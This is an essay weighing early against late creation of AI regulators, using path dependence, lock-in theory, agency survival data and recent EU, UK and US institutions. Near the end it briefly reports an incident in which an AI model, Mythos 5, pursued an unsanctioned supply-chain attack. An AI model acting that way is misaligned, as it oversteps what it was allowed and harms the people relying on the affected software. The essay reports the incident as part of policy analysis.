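# Setting up AI regulators early or late: accumulated practice against institutional lock-in

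## The question and what is already in place

Governments oversee many hazardous activities through permanent public bodies, such as aviation authorities that certify aircraft and medicines agencies that decide which drugs may be sold. Several governments have begun to build comparable bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), before anyone knows what the most powerful systems will be able to do. People disagree about whether this timing is wise. A body founded early has years to hire staff, test methods and make mistakes while less is at stake, but its design reflects what its founders believed at the time. A government that waits can use better information to design its regulator, but may not have enough time left to do so.

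A short version of the dispute took place in September 2021 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online discussion board. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act that April, and a user called MathiasKB posted a guide to the draft, *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?* The draft called for a supervisory authority in every member state and a European AI Board above them to settle disputes. MathiasKB argued that monitoring high-risk systems well is very hard and takes trial and error. If transformative AI ever needed monitoring, he or she wrote, the Act would ensure that Europe had institutions with "plenty of practice", and other countries could learn from the Board's successes and failures.

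A commenter agreed about the practice, and suspected that the Act was good on the whole, but raised two worries about starting early. Older institutions might suffer more from sclerosis, the loss of an institution's ability to adapt as procedures and vested interests build up around it. Inertia might also preserve features chosen when people understood less than they probably would later. These worries have different causes. Sclerosis comes with age, so even a regulator with a perfect founding design would be prone to it, and one founded in 2035 would eventually be too. A poor design that persists is the result of ignorance at the founding, so starting later would help with that problem, provided the later founders know more.

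MathiasKB had already made part of the commenter's case. The guide warned that flagship EU laws such as the GDPR (on data protection) and REACH (on chemicals) tend not to see major updates, so Europe would probably be stuck for a while with whatever passed. MathiasKB doubted that this precedent would hold if AI began to transform society rapidly and visibly, because the Commission would then readily propose large changes. MathiasKB also complained that every definition in the draft assumed specialized, narrow AI. By 9 December 2021, three months later, MathiasKB was reporting that the draft had gained a section on general-purpose systems. A law in force is harder to amend than a draft, because agencies and companies have arranged themselves around it.

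### Terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends on the AI's effects rather than its design or test scores, so people can agree on what would count as transformative even if they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

A regulator is a public body with a standing mandate to oversee an activity. It is separate from the rules it applies, since a government can set up a regulator with very few rules, or pass detailed rules and leave the courts to enforce them.

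Path dependence is the tendency of earlier choices to narrow or steer later ones, even after the reasons for the earlier choices have gone. For example, countries settled on different plugs when households owned few appliances and hardly anyone carried one abroad. People now travel abroad with several devices, and they still pack adapters.

Lock-in occurs when people know of a better arrangement but do not adopt it, because switching costs too much or someone blocks the change. Plugs come close to this. A single world standard would be more convenient, but a country that wants to switch has to replace the sockets in every building and live with two systems in the meantime. Path dependence can be weaker than lock-in. Sweden drove on the left for generations, then moved its traffic to the right overnight in 1967, after several years of preparation. Its early choice had shaped its roads for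 a long time without locking them in. The commenter's second worry is that people will see a fault in a regulator's early design and still be unable to fix it. That requires more than the early design influencing the later one, which is nearly certain.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem predates AI policy. In *The social control of technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge (1980) observed that while a technology is young, society can still change its course but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", as quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. A contributor to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quoted another line from the book: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". In the book's example, it would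 have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to predict what cars would eventually do to the air.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the dilemma and explains why knowledge of a technology's effects comes late. Early technologies are still changing, and their effects appear only as people build them into products, deploy them at scale and make them part of the economy. More study in advance can therefore fill only part of the gap. Collingridge attributed the difficulty of changing mature technologies to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. All four are easy to recognize in the AI industry, which builds data centers years ahead of demand and whose firms fear falling behind one another.

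Philosophers have recast the argument in a strict form that is too strong. It holds that control is impossible while a technology is young, because nobody knows what to change, and infeasible once it is mature, because change is too expensive. Yet cars acquired seat belts and catalytic converters long after they became common. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the control dilemma is not really a dilemma. There is still a trade-off, since knowledge grows over time while change gets harder, at rates that vary from case to case. Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless either. The book advises people deciding in ignorance to prefer decisions that are reversible, correctable and flexible, so that mistakes do less damage when they are discovered.

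The dilemma concerns technologies, but it also applies to a regulator, which people design before they can see its effects and may find hard to change afterwards. It favors acting on AI soon, before companies, customers and governments come to depend on systems that later turn out to be harmful. Yet it also favors waiting to set up the regulator, because founders working in 2021 or 2026 could not foresee what oversight of much stronger systems would require. However, if knowledge of a technology's effects comes mostly from watching it in use, a regulator whose staff do this full-time may shorten the period of ignorance. Waiting would keep the government's options open but leave it with less information for choosing among them.

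### Four things that can be fixed early

Setting up a regulator involves several decisions: whether to create a body, what its mandate is and where it sits in government, which definitions its statute contains, and how its staff work. There is no reason to expect all of these to become hard to change at the same rate.

How hard a government body is to close depends largely on who created it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the executive branch had set it up without formal authorization from Congress. A cabinet secretary could therefore rename it without a vote, and a later one might close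 it almost as easily. Ending a body created by law normally takes another law, and by then the body has a budget, employees and outside groups that want to keep it.

A regulator's mandate is harder to move than it looks because it borders on other mandates. In the EU, the AI Office inside the European Commission enforces the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. National market surveillance authorities enforce the law for AI systems already on the market, and further bodies advise or coordinate. Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act* calls the result a "bewildering combination of authorities". Moving a task within this arrangement means taking it away from the body that holds it. In the US, when House Democrats considered a select panel on AI in November 2026, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according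 to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Earlier that year, the sponsors of a 269-page AI draft had split it into 11 bills. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Congress drew most of those committee boundaries for other subjects, but they now affect which parts of an AI law can advance.

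Definitions are the most literal case of fixing something early, since a statute's wording stays in force until a legislature changes it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Verfassungsblog (2026) points out that only a few frontier developers can realistically be confident whether a model crosses that threshold. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* objects more broadly that the Act attaches a label with a largely fixed meaning to a technology that keeps changing. Some of the wording is also older than the systems it now governs. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* notes that the Act's high-risk categories predate the late rush to cover general-purpose models.

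Lawmakers can loosen a definition by letting someone else update it. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act let the Commission add new high-risk uses, but only within areas the law already listed. Responding to the Commission's consultation that year, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues asked it to broaden this power and add mechanisms to make adaptation work in practice. Some parts of a law can therefore be much harder to change than others. Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describes the final Act as a "legal exoskeleton" of hard law around softer technical standards. Kaminski argues that leaving so much to standards threatens both the substance and the legitimacy of the law.

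Working habits, the least visible of the four, include whom a body hires, what its staff accept as evidence, and how readily they challenge a company's account of its own product. A new director can begin to change these habits without asking parliament, but a parliament that wants to change them has no clause to amend, and outsiders may not notice that anything needs changing. MathiasKB expected an institution's culture and practices to be easiest to change in its first years, and so encouraged forum readers to consider working in the new European bodies early on. *Path dependence and its impact on long-term outcomes*, another essay from the effective altruism community, suggests that possibly most AI risks depend on institutional practices, including decision-making procedures, emergency stopgaps and norms. If that is right, a regulator with a well-drafted statute and bad routines could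 work less well than one with a badly drafted statute and good routines.

The four can vary independently, so a government could give a body a permanent legal existence and still let it rewrite its own thresholds, or put detailed definitions into law and leave their enforcement to a temporary office. The 2021 commenter spoke only of "features". The force of the objection depends on which features are meant and who could change them.

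### December 2026

Governments have already made part of this choice. The EU has its AI Office, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Britain has the AI Security Institute and the United States has CAISI, but both mainly test models and advise, so they are not full regulators. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan for a separate National AI Charter Authority, which has been published as a framework but not introduced as a bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI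 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain with a Republican in the White House. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was by then reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

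## How institutions become hard to change

Representative Trahan could still rework the FRONTIER Act in November 2026 because it was only a bill. Laws are harder to change once they are in force, and political scientists and economists have offered several explanations for this, which point to different remedies. A government can pay to replace an old arrangement that survives because replacing it is expensive, but money may not help if the arrangement survives because someone with a veto likes it.

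### Increasing returns

The most influential account of how institutions become hard to change began with the economist Brian Arthur, who studied why a technology that gains an early lead can keep it even when a rival would have been better in the long run. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applied Arthur's analysis to government. Pierson uses the term path dependence only for processes with increasing returns, in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive compared with the alternatives. This is narrower than the usual idea that earlier choices affect later ones.

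Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns, and a medicines regulator that requires clinical trials would meet all of them. Set-up costs are high, and the agency would have to pay again for databases and trained reviewers if it changed systems. People learn by doing, so reviewers get better at reading trial data and companies at producing it. Coordination matters because a trial is worth more to a company when hospitals, insurers and foreign regulators all accept the results. Finally, expectations adapt, so a company planning a drug ten years ahead designs its research for the system it expects, and its investment gives it a reason to defend that system.

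MathiasKB hoped the new European AI bodies would learn by doing. Such learning is the main benefit of founding a regulator early, but it is also one of the causes of the regulator's later rigidity. Staff who spend five years testing models in one way become good at it, which makes every other way look worse by comparison. Not all of what they learn adds to this rigidity, since some skills, such as questioning a company's engineers, would be useful under almost any method.

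Other institutions can also develop around the first one. The economist Douglass North, whose work Pierson draws on, argued that increasing returns are strongest where institutions and organizations have adapted to one another. If the rules reward piracy, North observed, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Auditors, standards committees, insurers and law firms might similarly build their expertise around an AI regulator's rules. Replacing the regulator would then disrupt all of them.

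Pierson argues that these effects are often stronger in politics than in markets. A company with an inefficient product loses customers to competitors, but a regulator rarely has competitors. It also has no measure like profit to show how well it is doing, so people may not notice a bad design or may disagree about which part is at fault. Elected officials also have short horizons. They would face the difficulties of a change now, while whoever holds office later would get the benefit. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to address the long-term finances of Social Security, the US public pension system. Stockman had little interest in using political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

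### The Pólya urn

Pierson illustrates increasing returns with the Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats the process. Red and black are equally likely to hold the majority in the long run. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black. The chance of drawing red next is two in three, and red's chance of a long-run majority has risen from 50 to 75 percent.

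A draw made much later changes the odds far less. Suppose that after 98 draws the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Red's chance of a long-run majority is then about 98 percent. If the next ball is black, that chance falls by less than one percentage point, to about 97 percent, whereas the first draw moved it by 25 points.

An early run is also hard to reverse. Four reds in a row at the start leave five red balls and one black. The quickest way back to an even split is then four blacks in a row, which has a chance of 1/6 × 2/7 × 3/8 × 4/9, or 1 in 126. Before the first draw, the chance of four blacks in a row was 1 in 5. Early draws matter more because they change the odds of all the later ones, even though the order of the draws doesn't affect the final count. Four reds followed by four blacks leave the same urn as four blacks followed by four reds.

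The urn is a poor model of a regulator. It can settle at any mixture of colors, whereas a country usually ends up with one licensing system. Pierson notes that a model with only two possible outcomes is probably closer to many real cases. The first draws are pure chance, while the founders of a regulator choose its design with some information and under pressure from lobbyists. Because balls never leave the urn, the model has no equivalent of staff retiring or companies failing. It also doesn't allow for people examining the result, disliking it and starting again.

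Governments do sometimes start again. Pierson cites Britain's shift to the metric system, which the government could order but a market could hardly have managed. Sweden's change of driving side was similar. Pierson regards metrication as a modest case because it cost relatively little and the main problem was getting everyone to switch at the same time. A government that wanted to replace an AI regulator could order everyone to switch at once, but it would also have to pay for new expertise.

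### Dependents and vetoes

Many cities limit the number of taxi licenses, and in some, licenses became very expensive. A driver who has borrowed money to buy one loses a lot of money if the city issues thousands more. Each passenger would gain only a little, and few passengers attend council meetings. By this stage, the original reason for the limit hardly matters. Companies can come to depend on safety rules in the same way. A large AI developer that has built a compliance department may prefer a complicated rule to a simple one that would make it easier for smaller rivals to enter the market.

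Supporters can also protect an agency from being closed. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four...* compares four agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment, while the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article's explanation is that a vibrant network of institutions and organizations around an agency can generate political support when Congress threatens it. Four cases cannot establish this, and a comparison of agencies that Congress tried to close leaves out any whose supporters were strong enough to deter an attempt.

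People who like an existing arrangement need to win at only one point in the legislative process. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, worked out what this means for an agency that departs from its instructions. Their model has two dimensions, but one is enough to show the idea. Suppose the House wants a rule with a strictness of 0, the Senate wants 40 and the president wants 100, and they compromise on 50. The agency then enforces the rule at 70. The House and Senate would like to pull it back, but the president prefers 70 to 50 and vetoes their bill. (The model leaves out veto overrides.)

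An agency's mistake can permanently change the law even when all sides condemn it. If the agency goes to 120, everyone wants a correction, but they will not get back to 50. The president, who wants 100, is as happy with 80 as with 120 and will veto anything below 80. The new law therefore lands at 80 or above, even though nobody's preferences have changed since the original deal.

Vetoes protect whatever policy is in place, including one that no legislature chose. For example, after Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1970, the courts required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prevent significant deterioration of air quality, which restricted development in places where the air was still clean. McCubbins and colleagues concluded that Congress could not restore its 1970 bargain, because the courts' policy suited some of those whose consent it needed.

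### Structures built to last

Some rigidity is deliberate. McCubbins and colleagues argued that because politicians cannot rely on correcting an agency afterwards, they try to settle its behavior in advance through its structure and procedures. They decide whom it must consult, what evidence it needs and who bears the burden of proof. Under US law as the three described it in 1989, a company had to prove a drug safe before selling it, while a chemical could stay on the market unless someone proved it dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, as it often is for a new technology, the burden of proof can decide the outcome.

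The aim is to "stack the deck" for the groups that the winning coalition favors. If it works, the agency runs on "autopilot" and adjusts to those groups' changing wishes without new laws. An AI statute that gave only developers a formal role in writing safety standards would have this effect even if it didn't specify what the standards should contain.

The political scientist Terry Moe put more weight on the fear of losing office. Politicians know that their opponents may soon be running the agency, so they give its leaders fixed terms, write detailed statutes and limit the president's control over it. These protections also bind the politicians who create them. In a passage Pierson quotes, Moe says that designers often "purposely create structures that even they cannot control".

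Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, points out a gap in this reasoning. An election that brings an agency's opponents to power may also give them the votes to repeal its protections. Lewis agrees that passing laws is hard, but argues that Congress often does not want to close these agencies. Agencies protected from presidential control stay closer to what the middle member of Congress wants, which changes more slowly than the president does. Lewis had to assume this closeness because no valid measure of policy covered all agencies.

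Deck-stacking can also fail to help the groups it was meant to favor. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines the US health agency's public consultation on changes to what Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, paid doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. This is one procedure in one program, but it suggests that founders may make a procedure permanent without getting the results they wanted from it, although the theory tends to link the two.

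### Procedure, founding and age

In 1977 Congress replaced the EPA's fairly informal way of making air pollution rules with one that required a more elaborate written record. McCubbins and colleagues think politicians often want the delay this kind of requirement causes, since it gives them time to stop an agency before a new rule acquires supporters. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, describes ossification, the lawyers' term for what happens as these requirements pile up. By the 1990s US rulemaking required so many procedures, analyses and outside reviews that agencies were beginning to look for alternatives, which gave the public less of a say. Under US administrative law, amending or repealing a rule usually takes the same process as making one, so added procedure also makes it harder to change rules that have stopped working.

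Each step may be reasonable by itself. A court wants to see the agency's reasons, the White House wants a cost estimate, and Congress wants small businesses to have a hearing. Evidence on the combined effect came slowly. Two decades after McGarity's article, Yackee and Yackee (2012) noted that prominent legal scholars had widely embraced the ossification thesis although nobody had seriously tested it empirically. By then, some scholars had already proposed drastic reforms.

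In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that founders build with the skills, technology and organizational models available at the time, before any of these procedures accumulate, and that organizations often keep the resulting form for decades. CAISI grew up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose scientists develop measurements and largely voluntary standards. A body with that origin will probably treat a dangerous AI model as something to measure, while one that began inside an intelligence service would probably focus first on who might steal it. Neither approach is wrong, but they would lead to different hiring, and the people hired would go on to choose their successors.

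In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) call the claim that an organization's early years shape its later development "often heard yet rarely investigated". Finding an old agency that still resembles its early form is easier than showing that its founding caused the resemblance, because the agency may have had the same task and critics throughout.

Stinchcombe's argument is about when an organization begins. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), explained why the time that passes afterwards could also matter. Lobby groups form slowly, because everyone would rather let others do the work of organizing, and once formed they seldom disband. A stable country therefore accumulates groups that bargain over shares of its income, which slows its decisions and its adoption of new technology. Olson pointed to the rapid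 growth of West Germany and Japan after 1945, when dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many such groups, and to the slower growth of Britain, where they had survived.

Some evidence supports the first half of this account. Pierson reports a study by Theda Skocpol of American associations that had enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (half that for groups open to only one sex). Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it when Skocpol counted. The study provides little evidence on whether such groups slow a country down. Olson was also writing about nations, so applying his idea to a single regulator requires a further inference. A regulator would probably become harder to change as each year added a few more exemptions, advisory committees and companies with something to lose. Founding it later would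 not prevent all of this, because the AI industry would also have years to organize without a regulator.

### When persistence is a mistake

An arrangement can last long without doing any harm. In a 1995 critique of the literature on increasing returns, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis distinguished harmless persistence from two kinds of error. Suppose a law identifies dangerous AI models by the computing power used to train them. If another measure would have worked equally well, keeping the first one does no harm. If a better measure turns up later that nobody could have known about when the law was passed, choosing computing power was an unforeseeable error. If legislators knew of the better measure and could have adopted it but chose the worse one, the error was avoidable.

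Liebowitz and Margolis argued that a mistake is inefficient, and therefore a concern, only if people could have avoided it with what they knew at the time. They thought such mistakes were rare in markets, because an investor who sees that a neglected product is better can make money from it. Economists had often cited the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior design that won through an early lead, but critics have disputed whether the alternatives were better.

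Pierson answers that public institutions mostly lack whatever protection markets offer. Nobody can patent a better regulator or raise venture capital to replace the old one. Unforeseeable error also matters more to the timing of AI regulation than Liebowitz and Margolis's argument would suggest. Legislators who must act today cannot be blamed for errors nobody could foresee. But if they could wait five years and learn enough to avoid those errors, acting today means choosing to accept them. That choice could still be right, since five years without a regulator may cause worse problems.

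### Change without replacement

Institutions are less rigid than the theories so far suggest. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), described how institutions can change a great deal without a dramatic break. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, legislators keep the old rules and add new ones, as Congress did with the EPA's procedures in 1977. In conversion, people use existing rules for a new purpose. The courts arguably did this with the Clean Air Act when they read it as requiring the protection of air that was already clean.

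The remaining process is drift, in which a rule's effect changes because circumstances change while its text stays the same. For example, if a law uses a computing-power threshold and better algorithms later allow developers to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law will cover a shrinking share of the danger. People who benefit from drift can block an update instead of having to win a vote for weaker rules, and blocking is easy in a legislature with many veto points.

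Regulators do adapt, as the political scientists point out, but the easiest changes may not be the ones they need. Layering is often easier than displacement because it takes nothing away from anyone, but after several rounds it can produce the pile of procedures that McGarity described. Conversion lets officials or judges respond to new technology faster than a legislature could, but it also lets them depart from what elected representatives agreed to.

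### How long agencies survive

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) compared the units inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973 to test the common claim that government agencies never die. Of the units that existed in 1923, 27, or about 15 percent, had gone by 1973. Kaufman admitted that the sample leaned towards survivors, because comparing only two dates missed any agency created and closed between them.

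Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead followed agencies from the start, using the federal government's manual to list 426 created between 1946 and 1997. The list excluded advisory, educational and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had closed. That is 59 percent, the figure given in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article says 62 percent. The true closure rate is higher, because agencies founded in the 1990s had only had a few years in which to close.

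Politics explained many of the closures. Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of closure in a given year was about 67 percent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office at its creation. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled both the White House and Congress when it founded the agency and the other party later controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. Lewis's 2004 article, which used nearly the same data, estimated that a regulatory agency had a 48 percent chance of surviving for 50 years, against 25 percent for other agencies. The data covered only 52 years, so these long-range figures depend heavily on the statistical model. Still, they suggest that an AI regulator created by Congress would be among the harder agencies to close.

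Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of closure peaks about five years after it is able to begin work. In their explanation, closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians first wait to learn how it performs. This pattern does not fit the idea that an institution becomes steadily harder to change from the day it opens.

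Boin and colleagues studied 63 bodies created in 1933–36, during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and 54 percent had lasted no more than 12 years. Of the bodies that closed, 83 percent did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, so most of the closures were not the work of Roosevelt's opponents. The founding design affected survival, but its effects changed as the organizations aged, and the researchers concluded that the capacity to adapt mattered as much as clever design.

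All these figures measure whether an organization survived, not whether its design or task did. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost its name, location and functions together, even if its staff carried on elsewhere, but not if the government only renamed it or moved it whole. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Four narcotics agencies disappeared when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, although the purpose was to enforce drug laws more strongly. The EPA would count as a survivor throughout the 1970s, even though courts and Congress changed what it had to achieve in clean-air regions and how it made its rules.

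Researchers disagree about how much an organization must change before it counts as having ended. *Organizational Demography* describes how the Dutch government renamed its air traffic body in 1998 to signal a more international role, and treats a name change as a significant act of political control that can end an organization's previous form. When Secretary Lutnick took the word "safety" out of CAISI's name, the body survived by Lewis's rule, but by the standard in *Organizational Demography* its first form had ended after less than two years.

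## The case for building regulators early

Supporters of early regulators argue, as MathiasKB did in 2021, that overseeing advanced AI is a skill people learn slowly, by doing it. A government that starts only when it needs the skill will make its beginner's mistakes on the most dangerous systems. Supporters also have to show that the head start is worth the risk, because mistakes made in setting up a regulator early may last for decades.

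An earlier EA Forum essay, *AI & Policy 1/3*, reached a similar conclusion from British experience. Policy-makers who cannot predict the future often leave decisions to people who will know more, as when Britain's Climate Change Act set carbon targets without specifying how to meet them. Nobody could yet tell which AI policies should be permanent, so the essay recommended building institutions that could decide well later. Because institutions improve slowly, through mistakes and corrections, its author wanted workable ones "as soon as possible". The author had only medium confidence in this and worried that a specialist in regulation would naturally see regulation as the answer.

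### What takes time

Writing a rule that requires monitoring is much easier than monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market. These reports contain little information about how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, behave after they reach the market. More detailed rules alone would not fix this, because regulators also need staff, money and technical infrastructure.

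Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to build infrastructure for testing models at scale. AISI says its researchers need somewhere to run untrusted code and a way to audit their calls to the companies' systems. These researchers are also hard to hire. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that AISI approached the commission in 2024 because it wanted some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields.

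AISI's history also suggests that this need not take years. The institute opened in November 2023. Within months it had begun testing models before their release and had hired 23 researchers since October, according to its *Third progress report*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it held back because of the model's hacking ability. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. It is hard to tell how much of that speed came from practice and how much from money. The same article puts AISI's government backing at £360 million, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for the year.

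An existing body can also grow quickly after a scare. When AI models caused security incidents during testing in 2026, Britain promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A government with no such body would first have had to create one.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) considered four kinds of crisis, including cyberattacks and a loss of control over AI, and asked whether each government capability would be usable in time without specific preparation. They judged that it would not be in the vast majority of cases. Existing institutions could absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis, but were much less ready for a loss of control. They assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, so the result is closer to an informed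 guess than a measurement.

### Seeing inside the companies

Regulators may find information harder to get than staff. A government engineer can buy a car and crash-test it, or take a medical device apart. The law professor Gillian Hadfield argues that AI is different because companies keep their methods secret and outsiders cannot afford to reproduce the largest models. Governments therefore know mostly what the companies choose to tell them.

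*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes new legal infrastructure, meaning the institutions and processes that produce rules. One part is a national registry of the most advanced models, which Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed in 2023. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained and tested a model and what risks they knew of, but they would not have to meet any safety standard. The registry's staff would build expertise, and the registry could become the "seed crystal" for whatever agencies the evidence later supported.

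A registry partly answers the worry about founding a regulator in ignorance, because it only has to decide what to ask, while a licensing body has to decide what is safe. The three suggested starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government's knowledge ended there. They did not claim that danger began at that size. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science*, makes the broader point that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. A registry could still cover the wrong models, though, and Hadfield accepts that smaller ones may turn out to need regulation.

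Supporters of early institutions disagree about how inventive the designs should be. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also propose regulatory markets, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private firms to compete at overseeing AI companies. A firm that failed to deliver those outcomes could lose its license. *AI & Policy 1/3* lists regulatory markets among the untested ideas to be very wary of. An untried design would give a government more to learn, but it would also be more likely to contain a serious mistake from the start.

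### When early mistakes are cheap

Suppose ten dangerous flaws appear in AI systems each year. A new team of testers catches five of them and an experienced team catches nine. Each missed flaw does £1 million of damage while AI is weak and £1 billion once it is powerful. A team that starts in the weak period misses five flaws in its first year, which costs £5 million. By the powerful period it misses one a year, which costs £1 billion. A team that starts in the powerful period misses five in its first year, which costs £5 billion. Starting early saves £4 billion in that year alone.

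The saving disappears if the older team has tested only weak systems, because it will then miss five flaws as well. The example also leaves out mistakes that persist. A tester who misses a flaw can do better next time, but a poor definition in a statute may stay there. A definition that does £1 million of damage a year at first could do £1 billion a year later unless someone corrects it before the stakes rise.

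How much a regulator learns from starting early depends partly on how it treats its own errors. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends organizational cultures that "reward revision rather than penalise it". A regulator whose critics treat every change of mind as a scandal will learn slowly, even if it is set up early.

Some consequences of regulating late may be impossible to correct. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. One is the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model might take 10,000 chips or more, which inspectors could find in a few large data centers. Running it might take only a handful, and nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. Barnett recommends accepting relatively small sacrifices now to keep the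 option of restraint open. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and the list leaves out badly designed regulators, so it cannot be used to compare that danger with the danger of acting too late.

The period when regulators can learn with little at stake may already be ending. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation into an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services that others rely on). A regulator founded in 2027 would be learning on models at least that capable.

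### Copying, and an agency for the world

Other countries have learned from Britain, as MathiasKB expected. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten countries have set up institutes similar to Britain's AISI, often with British help. Several of them use Inspect, the testing software that AISI released publicly in 2024. This copying saves a lot of work, but institutes that use the same software could miss the same problems.

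If governments can successfully copy each other's regulators, that also weakens the case for every government to start early. A few governments could start first and make the mistakes, and the rest could adopt a better design later. Those few would bear most of the risk of lock-in, and the others would still benefit from their experience.

Copying also leaves most countries using systems that others designed. This is one reason Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, want an international AI agency. Both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they warn that many states will import rules and tools they had no say in making. Their agency would keep a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build their own capacity.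 It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States and China, though they regard both countries' participation as indispensable in the long run.

Chesterman and Hall want the agency in place before a crisis because it is "almost always cheaper to build guardrails before disaster" than to repair the damage. They attribute this lesson to past technological revolutions but give no examples. Even if they are right, a new agency might not prevent the disaster, especially one that depends on companies outside its members' control. Such dependence became a problem for Britain two months after their article appeared.

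### Experts or powers

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days. AI minister Kanishka Narayan conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

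AISI's record shows that experts without legal powers can recruit specialists, build secure test systems and publish methods for others to copy. Getting information from developers depends more on legal powers. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, distinguishes between an investigator who relies on the goodwill of the investigated and one who can legally demand internal documents. Hadfield's registry would fall into the second category, since a developer would face penalties for incomplete disclosure. Business customers would also have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly stop its commercial use by suspending the registration.

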